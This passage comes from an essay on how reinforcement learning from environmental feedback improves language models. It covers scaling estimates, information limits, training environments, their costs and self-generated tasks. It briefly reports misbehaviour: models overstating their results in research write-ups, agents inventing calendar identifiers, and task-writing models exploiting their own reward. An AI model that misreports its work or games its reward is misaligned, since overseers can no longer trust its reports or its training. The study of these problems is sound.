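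Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models did more than retrieve solutions from their pretraining data. That rules out any version of the elicitation view in which a model can only reproduce what people already know. The proofs don't show whether reinforcement learning created the ability, because a base model might also combine known steps in new ways given enough attempts.

The companies' descriptions of their systems do not show whether environmental feedback creates new abilities. OpenAI credits "an internal OpenAI model" with disproving a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Neither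 description specifies how the model was trained. There are also questions about the role of outside mathematicians' unpublished research in the Navier–Stokes proof.

OpenAI's researchers have said more about an earlier model, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, rather than formal proof checking. Sheryl Hsu, a member of the team, told Scientific American that they also let the model think for hours, which gave surprising gains. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking time therefore both contributed to the model's performance. However, rewards for hard-to-verify tasks may depend on judgments of the answer. The models of 2026 may also have been trained differently.

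A fair test would give the base model the same tools, time and number of attempts as the trained one. Access to a proof checker matters because it can reject failed attempts while a model is working, without any training. AlphaProof comes closer to such a test than the newer systems, because versions from earlier in its reinforcement learning could not match the final version's success rate even with far more search. This suggests that, in formal mathematics at least, reinforcement learning did more than reduce the number of attempts needed.

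### Inventing a training method

Models have been much less successful at producing something new in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as self-distillation policy optimisation, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the paper that introduced it. They ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

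*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged that they had made little progress on the questions.

Lack of feedback cannot fully explain the Epoch result, since the models could run experiments and measure whether a method worked. But running an experiment requires far more resources than checking a proof, so they could try far fewer ideas. Epoch tested only one invention and did not compare the models with their base models, so its result is evidence about how far the models' abilities extend, but provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning created those abilities.

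## How the gains grow with computing power

InstructGPT's gain was large and cheap, but developers cannot repeat it just by extending the same training, because the model eventually learns to exploit the reward model. If environmental feedback is to be the main source of further progress, it has to keep improving models as developers spend more on it, and those improvements have to remain affordable.

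Developers use computing power once to train a model with reinforcement learning, and again each time the trained model answers a question. The computing power used to answer is called inference compute, and most of it goes to the long reasoning the model writes before its answer.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) gives the best-known pessimistic estimate. It draws on two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. One plots the model's accuracy on AIME problems against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. Both cover roughly a hundredfold increase in compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the compute by the same factor. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33 to 66 per cent with RL compute and from about 20 to 80 per cent with inference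 compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that it takes 10,000 times the RL compute to get the gain that 100 times the inference compute brings.

Ord's arithmetic is roughly right. If accuracy follows a straight line, a rise from 33 to 66 per cent over a hundredfold increase in compute means that going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 4,300 times the compute. If it follows a logistic S-curve, which levels off near 0 and 100 per cent, it takes about 11,000 times. A later OpenAI chart of o1 and its successor, o3, shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase. The same two methods give 7,400 and 4,500. Ord's round number is near the top of this range, but even the lowest estimate is more than 40 times the increase needed for inference.

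The bigger weakness is the small amount of data. Both training curves come from one company and one kind of test. Ord also compares finished models and finds that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same accuracy. This fits his rule, because OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3. He finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5, but this is weak support because he does not know how much RL compute OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI may also have built o3 on a newer base model than o1, in which case less of the improvement came from RL.

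Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recommends treating the 10,000 figure with caution for similar reasons. It adds that OpenAI had little need to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the total cost, so later training may have had better returns.

Ord also estimates how much more RL compute would match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, each of which used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Two earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times the inference compute gives a similar gain. Ord doubles the number of zeros for RL, which gives a million times the RL compute. This estimate is much less secure than the first, since it combines OpenAI's charts with results from other systems, and one of the two studies was about board games.

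### What developers have spent

Poor returns did not matter much while RL was a small part of training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. But RL's share grew quickly. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggests that RL had used about as much compute as pretraining.

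Ord calculates that raising RL compute from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only about 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected another jump or two in reasoning ability before further growth in RL compute began to raise the total substantially.

These figures all describe models from 2025 or earlier, and leading companies usually keep such numbers confidential. Models have improved greatly since then, but this is weak evidence about the returns to RL compute without figures for how much of it they used.

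Ord also concludes that RL helps mainly by making longer reasoning useful, so users have to pay for the gain every time they use the model. A commenter on the forum version of his essay, *How well does RL scale*, objected that RL also raises the level at which more thinking stops helping, so no amount of extra inference would make an older model match a newer one on the hardest tasks. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive and said his point was about who pays for it and when.

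Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold each year. To score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third. This helps users who can wait, but the most capable model will still be expensive when it first comes out.

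### How much a pass or fail can teach

A possible reason for poor returns is that each rollout provides very little information. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is what a fair coin toss reveals. If a rollout succeeds with probability *p*, finding out whether it succeeded provides, on average,

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when the chance of success is 50 per cent, 0.47 bits at 10 per cent and 0.08 bits at 1 per cent, because a failure that was almost certain reveals almost nothing. The length of the attempt does not appear in the formula. An agent may write a million tokens over several hours and still receive at most one bit.

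In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information through most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a rollout of 10,000 tokens provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less.

R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts gave at most 5.3 million bits of information about which answers were correct. Ord estimates that pretraining gets that much from 1.8 million tokens, about as much text as fifteen novels. Yet so little information was enough to improve R1-Zero's performance on AIME substantially. A little information can evidently improve a model a lot when the base model already has most of what it needs, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues' short programs also suggest.

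The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that this is because most of the information in a pretraining token concerns details of wording that do not affect whether a task succeeds, whereas a reward concerns only success. According to the post, RL still cannot make changes that need very many bits, such as teaching a model language from scratch. Developers must first train the model on similar material until it succeeds reasonably often. On this account, progress from RL depends on continued progress in the training before it.

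Ord suspects that the shortage of information will make the gains from RL narrow. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised even their developers, because pretraining covered thousands of subjects nobody had targeted. He expects fewer such surprises from RL. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. This fits Ord's prediction that gains will be uneven, although two models with 12 and 14 billion parameters are a small test.

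Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that the information argument does not fully explain the slope in OpenAI's charts. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining at every stage, its line on a logarithmic chart would move to the right but stay just as steep. The line gets flatter only if the inefficiency grows during training.

Longer rollouts could have this effect. R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during training, roughly in proportion to the number of updates. When length grows this way, total compute grows with the square of the number of updates, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many updates. Ord accepted the correction and thought that longer rollouts might explain part of the slope. His estimates imply that RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as pretraining for the same gain, while the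 other participant guessed 1.5 to 2 times as many.

### Predictable curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues give a more optimistic account. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models with different RL methods, mostly on mathematics, and regularly tested them on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The average pass rate followed this curve:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

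Here *C* is the RL compute spent so far, *R_C* is the pass rate at that point and *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start. The ceiling, *A*, is the pass rate that training approaches but never exceeds. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

If *B* is 2, which is close to the value for the team's best method, the model has made 50 per cent of its possible gain at *C*_mid, 80 per cent at twice that compute, 94 per cent at four times and 99 per cent at ten times. Further training adds almost nothing unless the developer changes something else.

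The curve's main use is forecasting. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and its predictions for the next 50,000 closely matched the actual results. They also accurately predicted a larger model's results at 45,000 GPU-hours from its first 16,000. These forecasts extend to only two or three times the compute used to fit the curve, whereas Ord's argument is about factors of ten and more. Cheng and colleagues also tested such curves and found that their reliability depended on the training problems and on the subject of the test.

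Developers can raise the ceiling. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing 32,000 tokens of output instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but eventually raised the ceiling. Training on more problems at once also raised it. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Continued gains therefore seem to require better base models and methods as well as more RL.

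The curve is also much steeper than Ord's. With *B* at 2, a model needs only four times the compute to go from 20 to 80 per cent of its possible gain. This does not directly contradict Ord's figure of 10,000 times, because Khatri and colleagues measured progress towards the ceiling for one set of problems, while Ord measured accuracy on a contest over a much larger training effort. A developer could get quick gains from each set of problems and still need a lot of compute to keep improving. Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that the slope Ord found may not hold for newer algorithms, because the best method's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's.

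### The gain so far in compute terms

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a compute-equivalent gain for reasoning training, which combines fine-tuning on examples of reasoning with RL. The researchers fitted a curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's ordinary models to their pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, the likely starting point for o1, would have needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the central estimate was a gain of about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

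Gains of that size are rare. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI companies often find 1.2-fold improvements, sometimes twofold and only occasionally tenfold. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the cost of training these models.

The estimate includes the benefit of longer reasoning. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its extended thinking mode, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each contributes a factor of about 3. Ord used the same data to argue that longer thinking contributes most of the gain. Much of the disagreement is about how to count the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 writes even without extended thinking, when it uses two to three times as many as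 Claude 3.5. Epoch AI attributes all of Claude 3.7's advantage without extended thinking to training, whereas Ord compares the models at equal length.

The figures of 10 here and 3,900 for InstructGPT measure different things, so they don't show that human feedback gave a gain 390 times larger. The InstructGPT figure is based on raters' preferences, and making GPT-3 larger did little to improve its ratings. The figure for reasoning models is based on correct answers to hard questions, where more pretraining compute helps a great deal. GPT-4o had also already been trained with human feedback, so its reasoning gain came on top of that.

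It is fairer to compare human feedback and reasoning training on the same kind of test. On standard accuracy benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues found no gain for InstructGPT on many tests, while Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved on about 90 per cent of the benchmarks it checked. OpenAI reportedly found that an early version of o1 was little better than GPT-4o at everyday writing. Reasoning training has the better record on questions with checkable answers, and human feedback on producing text that people like to read.

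### Learning more from each attempt

More detailed rewards are one response to the shortage of information. A reward that counts how many of 12 checks an attempt passes has 13 possible values, so it can provide up to 3.7 bits. Written feedback can provide far more. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* points out that an evaluator has usually worked out why an attempt failed, but ordinary RL uses only the score.

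In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to learn from critiques. Llama answers a question, a much larger Qwen model criticises the answer, and Llama tries again. The finished model has to work without critiques, so the aim is to improve its first answer, but ordinary RL on the whole conversation mostly improved the second.

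The researchers tried two solutions. The first trains the model to give its revised answer immediately, without seeing the critique. The advantage of a revised answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of first attempts are right and every revised answer is right, each revised answer has an advantage of +0.75. GRPO would give each an advantage of zero, because it would compare the revised answers with one another. The second solution adds a task to ordinary RL, training the model to predict the critique that its answer will get.

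The table shows results for first answers. The last two rows are scores from 1 to 10 that a language model gave to pieces of writing.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, single attempt | GRPO, with critique and second attempt | Learning from revised answers | Learning to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (grid puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
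| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (fiction) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains over GRPO were very large on two of the puzzles and only 2 to 4 points on MATH-500. When the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence that only said whether the answer was correct, the model generally did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the model it was teaching, and some of the improvement may have come from its greater knowledge. A developer training the most capable model would have no such critic. These critiques are also a model's judgments, unlike error messages from a program.

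Feedback Descent, a method from Stanford AI Lab, uses accumulated critiques to repeatedly revise a piece of text, such as the written formula of a molecule, without changing the model's parameters. In drug design, it needed 3.8 times fewer simulations than an RL method. In Song and colleagues' tests, Feedback Descent beat GRPO on fiction but solved only 5.5 per cent of the Knights and Knaves puzzles, no better than the untrained model. Storing lessons as text seems to work better for improving a single output than for teaching a general skill.

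In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model without a stronger critic. The model attempts a task, receives the environment's feedback, and writes a reflection on what to change. It then tries again with the reflection in its prompt. RL rewards both attempts, and it rewards the reflection according to the result of the second attempt. The model also learns to reproduce successful second attempts without the reflection, and it keeps useful reflections in a memory for later tasks.

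Experiments compared the new method with ordinary RL on FrozenLake and Sokoban, two grid games whose rules the model had to discover by playing, and on HotpotQA, where it searches for information to answer questions. Ordinary RL had ten rollouts per task, and the new method had five for each of its two attempts, to keep the amount of computation about equal.

In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an average reward of 0.87, compared with 0.06 after ordinary RL. The task rewarded only complete success, so ordinary RL had few successes to learn from. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model improved much less, from 0.04 to 0.20, so the benefit may depend on how well a model can diagnose its own mistakes. The largest gain in FrozenLake was 27 points. In HotpotQA, where partly correct answers already earned some reward, it was 11 points.

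These results suggest that the limit of one bit per rollout comes from the usual method and not from environments, which often return much more than a pass or fail. The advantage is less certain to hold in a large training run, because both studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Khatri and colleagues found that methods that lead on a small compute budget can fall behind on a large one.

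## How much human judgment environmental training still needs

An environment can score millions of attempts without anyone reading them, but people first have to choose the tasks, define success and look for faults. On one view, environmental feedback therefore moves human work earlier and adds to human feedback without replacing it. *From RLHF to RL Environments*, the abstract of a 2025 talk by Invisible, which sells training data, describes a transition from RLHF to verifiable rewards but still calls for evaluations "informed by human expertise" to capture judgment, tone and strategy. The counterargument is that models can now write tasks and the programs that check them, so the human share should keep shrinking.

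### Building one environment

Calendar Gym is a simulated calendar system in which an agent books meetings and changes who can see or edit a calendar. Turing, a company that sells training environments, built it for OpenEnv, an open-source framework from Meta and Hugging Face that connects environments to training software. Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) describes the design, and OpenEnv's maintainers discuss it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026).

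Turing first had to choose a kind of task, and it picked calendars because they involve conflicting bookings, shared permissions and information that some users cannot see. Even four users and 11 calendars allow billions of combinations of permissions. Turing then gave the agent more than 25 tools, modelled on Google Calendar's, for actions such as listing calendars, creating an event or adding a permission.

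A database query checks whether the agent succeeded. In one task, the agent must give Alice write access to Bob's project calendar. The query counts the entries that make Alice a "writer" or "owner" of that calendar, and the agent succeeds if the count is 1. Turing says this needs no human judgment, which is true of running the query, but somebody had to decide that "owner" was also acceptable, although it gives Alice more power than the task requires. The query also wouldn't detect whether the agent had given Alice access to Bob's private calendar, unless the designer added a check for that.

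Developers must also decide how to reward the agent. Turing's sample formula adds 1 point for success and subtracts 0.5 for failure. It adds 0.2 if the agent has taken fewer than five steps, and 0.1 if it edits an existing entry, but subtracts 0.1 if it creates a new one. These values are based on a designer's opinion of how a good assistant works. In a sample exchange, the agent earns a full point for only listing the calendars, so a developer would also have to decide how much such steps should count compared with finishing the job.

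The wording of a task can matter as much as its check. Agents succeeded 89 per cent of the time when the request to give Alice access named the calendar's exact identifier, but only 41 per cent when it used an ordinary description, such as "Bob's project calendar". Some agents took the first calendar that seemed to match, and others invented an identifier. A human assistant who was unsure could ask Bob, but in the environment the designer has already decided which calendar Bob means, and an agent that makes a different but reasonable choice fails. The more a task resembles a real request, the more its designer has to judge what an assistant should infer.

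Developers then have to remove faulty tasks. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter. One founder said that a task no model solves may be impossible, so another person should try it without seeing the solution. Several interviewees wanted a model to solve each task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. As training continues, a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time.

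Some faults appear only when a person looks at the model's work. Sergio Paniego, an OpenEnv maintainer, trained a model to paint watercolours with code and found that an attempt scored zero whenever the rendering software timed out. Because these scores reflected software failures rather than bad paintings, Paniego excluded those attempts. In another OpenEnv environment, automatic checks rewarded the model for drawing bicycle-like shapes, although it had not learned to draw the pelican that was also required.

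### What laboratories pay

Contracts for environments are private, so most prices come from interviews and job advertisements. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a price for simple copies of websites. Barber and Denain's interviewees supplied most of the other prices. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's report on what recruiters offer experts.

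| What the laboratory pays for | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Contract with an environment company | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
| An hour of an attorney's time | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
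| An hour of a condensed-matter physicist's time | $170 | PYMNTS |
| An hour of a software engineer's time | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. At $200 to $2,000 each, the 1,700 expert-written tasks in Surge AI's coding run would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million. By comparison, DeepSeek valued all the computing time for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at $202,000.

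*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, published by Mechanize, which sells tasks, argues that buyers should pay for quality because each task uses so much computing power. It assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. Mechanize takes the figure of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but R1-Zero made 16 attempts per question, which would reduce the total to $600. Other developers do use 64 attempts for software agents, so 64 is still plausible.

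Total spending on environments is large but much smaller than spending on computing power. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2026 was about $19 billion.

Companies that supply human experts are also growing quickly. Mercor, one of the largest, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier, according to a financial document reported by The Information and cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). About 91 per cent of that revenue came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor paid about two thirds of it, or roughly $400 million, to contractors. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that its network now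 has more than five million experts. Mercor also bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in.

Mercor's contractors grade answers as well as build tasks, so its revenue does not show how much developers spend on environments. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but that total does not show spending on environments either. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that nobody has given a separate figure for environments. Still, these amounts suggest that human work is not yet disappearing from training.

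Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers used to buy labels but now want tasks, environments and programs that check results. They pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of how a real user behaved, and around 10,000 yuan for a record of a complete job.

Paying people does not guarantee good tasks. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the final price was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Workers labelled the first 5 per cent carefully and padded out the rest. Buyers now train models with and without a supplier's data and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. Experts can also approve flawed tasks. Developers had checked the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand, but an audit of 138 of them found substantial problems in 59.4 per cent. OpenAI has stopped using the set.

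### Tasks that nobody writes by hand

Developers can automate much of the work of building programming tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to software projects) from the code-hosting site GitHub. A language model works out how to install each project, and a computer runs its tests. A task is valid if at least one test fails before the change, all the failing tests pass after it, and the other tests still pass. This leaves 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

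No one has to write new tasks for this method, but its training data comes from the past work of programmers who found, described and fixed the bugs and wrote the tests. *SETA* (2026) also builds its command-line environments from material that people have validated.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to train a language model without human-written tasks. The same model proposes and solves problems based on short Python programs. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. When the model proposes a program and an input, Python runs the program to get the answer, so nobody has to supply one.

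A proposal enters training only if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of dangerous packages and gives the same output twice. The solver earns a reward for a correct answer, and the proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The proposer earns a reward of 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that the solver gets right seven times. The proposer therefore learns to write problems that are hard but possible. As the solver improves, old problems earn less and the proposer has to find harder ones.

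The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. The model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although all its practice problems were about code. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. This trend supports the view that stronger models will need fewer human-written tasks.

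Zhao and colleagues report that their best model beat models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. It led the next-best model, which used 57,000 problems, by 1.8 points, but it started from the coding version of Qwen, while the other started from the general version. When Zhao and colleagues also started from the general version, their model averaged about 46.8 per cent, below the other model's 48.6. Among models that started from the coding version, theirs led by about 6 points. Self-made problems therefore seem to have been about as useful as human-selected ones for models of this size.

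*Absolute Zero* still relied on people in several ways. The initial model had learned from human text and code, and the researchers chose the three kinds of problem, the rewards and the rules for valid programs. They also supplied one example program, which returned its input, although they say the model could have begun without it. The method depends on Python, which provides a correct answer to every valid problem using very little computation. A model could invent questions about medical advice just as easily, but running code would not answer them. The rewards depended only on correctness and format, and a Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote reasoning that the researchers found alarming.

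Self-made tasks can also ruin a model. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studied a similar arrangement, in which one role writes programs and the other predicts their output. Without the filter that decides which tasks enter training, the model collapsed irreversibly under every reward design the researchers tried. They saw the same collapse in a small artificial language that the model could not have learned in pretraining, so quirks of Python were not the cause. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that collapse is the normal result when either the filter or the reward's connection to reality fails. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reviews other research, which found that long runs stopped improving because the role that writes tasks had learned to exploit its own reward. The filter can run automatically, but so far people have designed it.

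In *RESYN* (2026), He, Weir and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 keywords and asked it to write eight whole environments for each. Each environment is a program that generates problems at five levels of difficulty and checks the answers. In one, a model must find the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers, and higher levels use larger grids. The program calculates this path itself, so it can check answers even if Claude can't solve the puzzle by reasoning.

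Claude also reviewed the environments and revised those that failed. Then He and colleagues removed any whose problems did not get harder at higher levels, which left 418. They used 16,000 problems from these environments to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| Big-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
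| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

Many of the keywords came from showing Claude sample problems from Big-Bench Hard, so the training topics partly matched the first test. The mathematics results are better evidence of a general gain. People also contributed more than the word "autonomously" in the paper's subtitle suggests. The researchers added keywords for algorithms and data structures by hand, removed topics that a program could not check, and wrote the standards for Claude's reviews. They also started with an instruction-tuned model so that it would not have to learn to follow instructions and format answers.

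*EnvLunch* draws tasks directly from a database. It runs random valid actions, shows the agent only the final result and asks it to find actions that produce the same result. Liu and colleagues found that this helped more than having a model write tasks for the same databases. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists many other systems that generate environments, including some that target an agent's particular weaknesses, but warns that individual environments alone cannot provide enough varied and reliable experience.

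### Essays, advice and taste

A program can check an essay's length or spelling but not whether its argument is interesting. For such work, developers often use a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. A rubric for legal advice might give three points for citing the right statute, two for dealing with the main objection and one for being clear to a client. A language model scores each answer against the rubric, and the total becomes the reward.

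Rubrics use human judgment more efficiently than rankings do, because an expert writes the standard once and a model can apply it to thousands of answers. Kourabi and Patel report that contractors help write rubrics, tasks and solutions, and that people still wrote most rubrics in January 2026, although some companies were trying to automate this. Some rubric items, such as whether an answer cites the right statute, may be close to automatic checks, but judging whether the advice is clear is still a matter of opinion. A rubric score is therefore not environmental feedback in the sense used here.

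Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, studied how to make model judges more accurate. An ordinary judge gives a single score, and two different attempts often tie. In tests on command-line tasks, ties made up 27 per cent of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues instead use the probability that the judge assigns to every possible score:

$$\text{score}=p_1s_1+p_2s_2+\dots+p_Gs_G$$

Here *s*₁ to *s_G* are the possible scores, and *p*₁ to *p_G* are the probabilities the judge assigns to them. If a judge assigns a probability of 60 per cent to a score of 15 and 40 per cent to a score of 10, the attempt gets 13. An ordinary judge would give it 15. The judge repeats the evaluation several times for each of several criteria, and the reward is the average of the results.

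Using 20 possible scores raised the judge's accuracy at telling a successful attempt from a failed one from 73.1 to 77.5 per cent. Averaging three criteria gave 78.3 per cent, compared with 75.2 to 76.4 for each criterion alone. The judge was still wrong in more than a fifth of comparisons, even on tasks where tests had established which attempt succeeded. Essays have no such test results, so researchers can only check whether people agree with the judge. The scores helped in reinforcement learning, but in mathematics they reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of only about 1.1.

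Developers can also provide examples of good work instead of describing it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined human demonstrations with verifiable rewards. Alongside the language model, they trained a second network, called a discriminator, to estimate the probability that a person wrote a given answer. The reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[\,y\text{ passes the check}\,]\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

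The first factor is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is human work, and φ selects the features the discriminator receives, so the researchers can decide which human qualities the model should imitate. A program that fails its tests scores 0, however human it looks. One that passes scores 0.8 if the discriminator's estimate is 80 per cent, and 0.1 if it is 10 per cent.

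Damani and colleagues first tried this on bug fixing, using 22,000 human-written fixes. Models trained only on test results fixed many bugs but tended to rewrite the whole program, even when told not to, which makes a fix hard to review. Models trained only to copy human fixes made small changes but often failed the tests. The combined reward raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, about the same as training on test results alone achieved, and kept the changes about as small as a person's.

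The second experiment used 25,000 popular stories from Reddit. With the combined method, a model judge preferred the generated story to a human one in 22 per cent of comparisons, up from 2 per cent. The stories were also more varied, and closer to human ones in features such as tone and pacing, than those from a model trained only on the judge's choices. But the supposedly verifiable part of the reward was also a model's preference, so the experiment combined two forms of human influence and had no environmental feedback. Bug fixing is better evidence that the two kinds of feedback complement each other. Even in bug fixing, the discriminator rewards resemblance to human work, so it would discourage a style better than any in the examples.

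A model can also be trained without a checker or a judge. In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for answers that would change its parameters least if it trained on them. These tend to be answers that already fit the model well. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 69.8 per cent on mathematics tests, compared with 67.1 per cent after training on correct answers and 42.6 per cent before. Qwen models also improve with random rewards, so this is weak evidence that the method identifies good answers. If used on essays, such a reward would strengthen the model's existing habits, including any it had learned from people, without giving it a new standard of quality.

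### Whether the skill carries over

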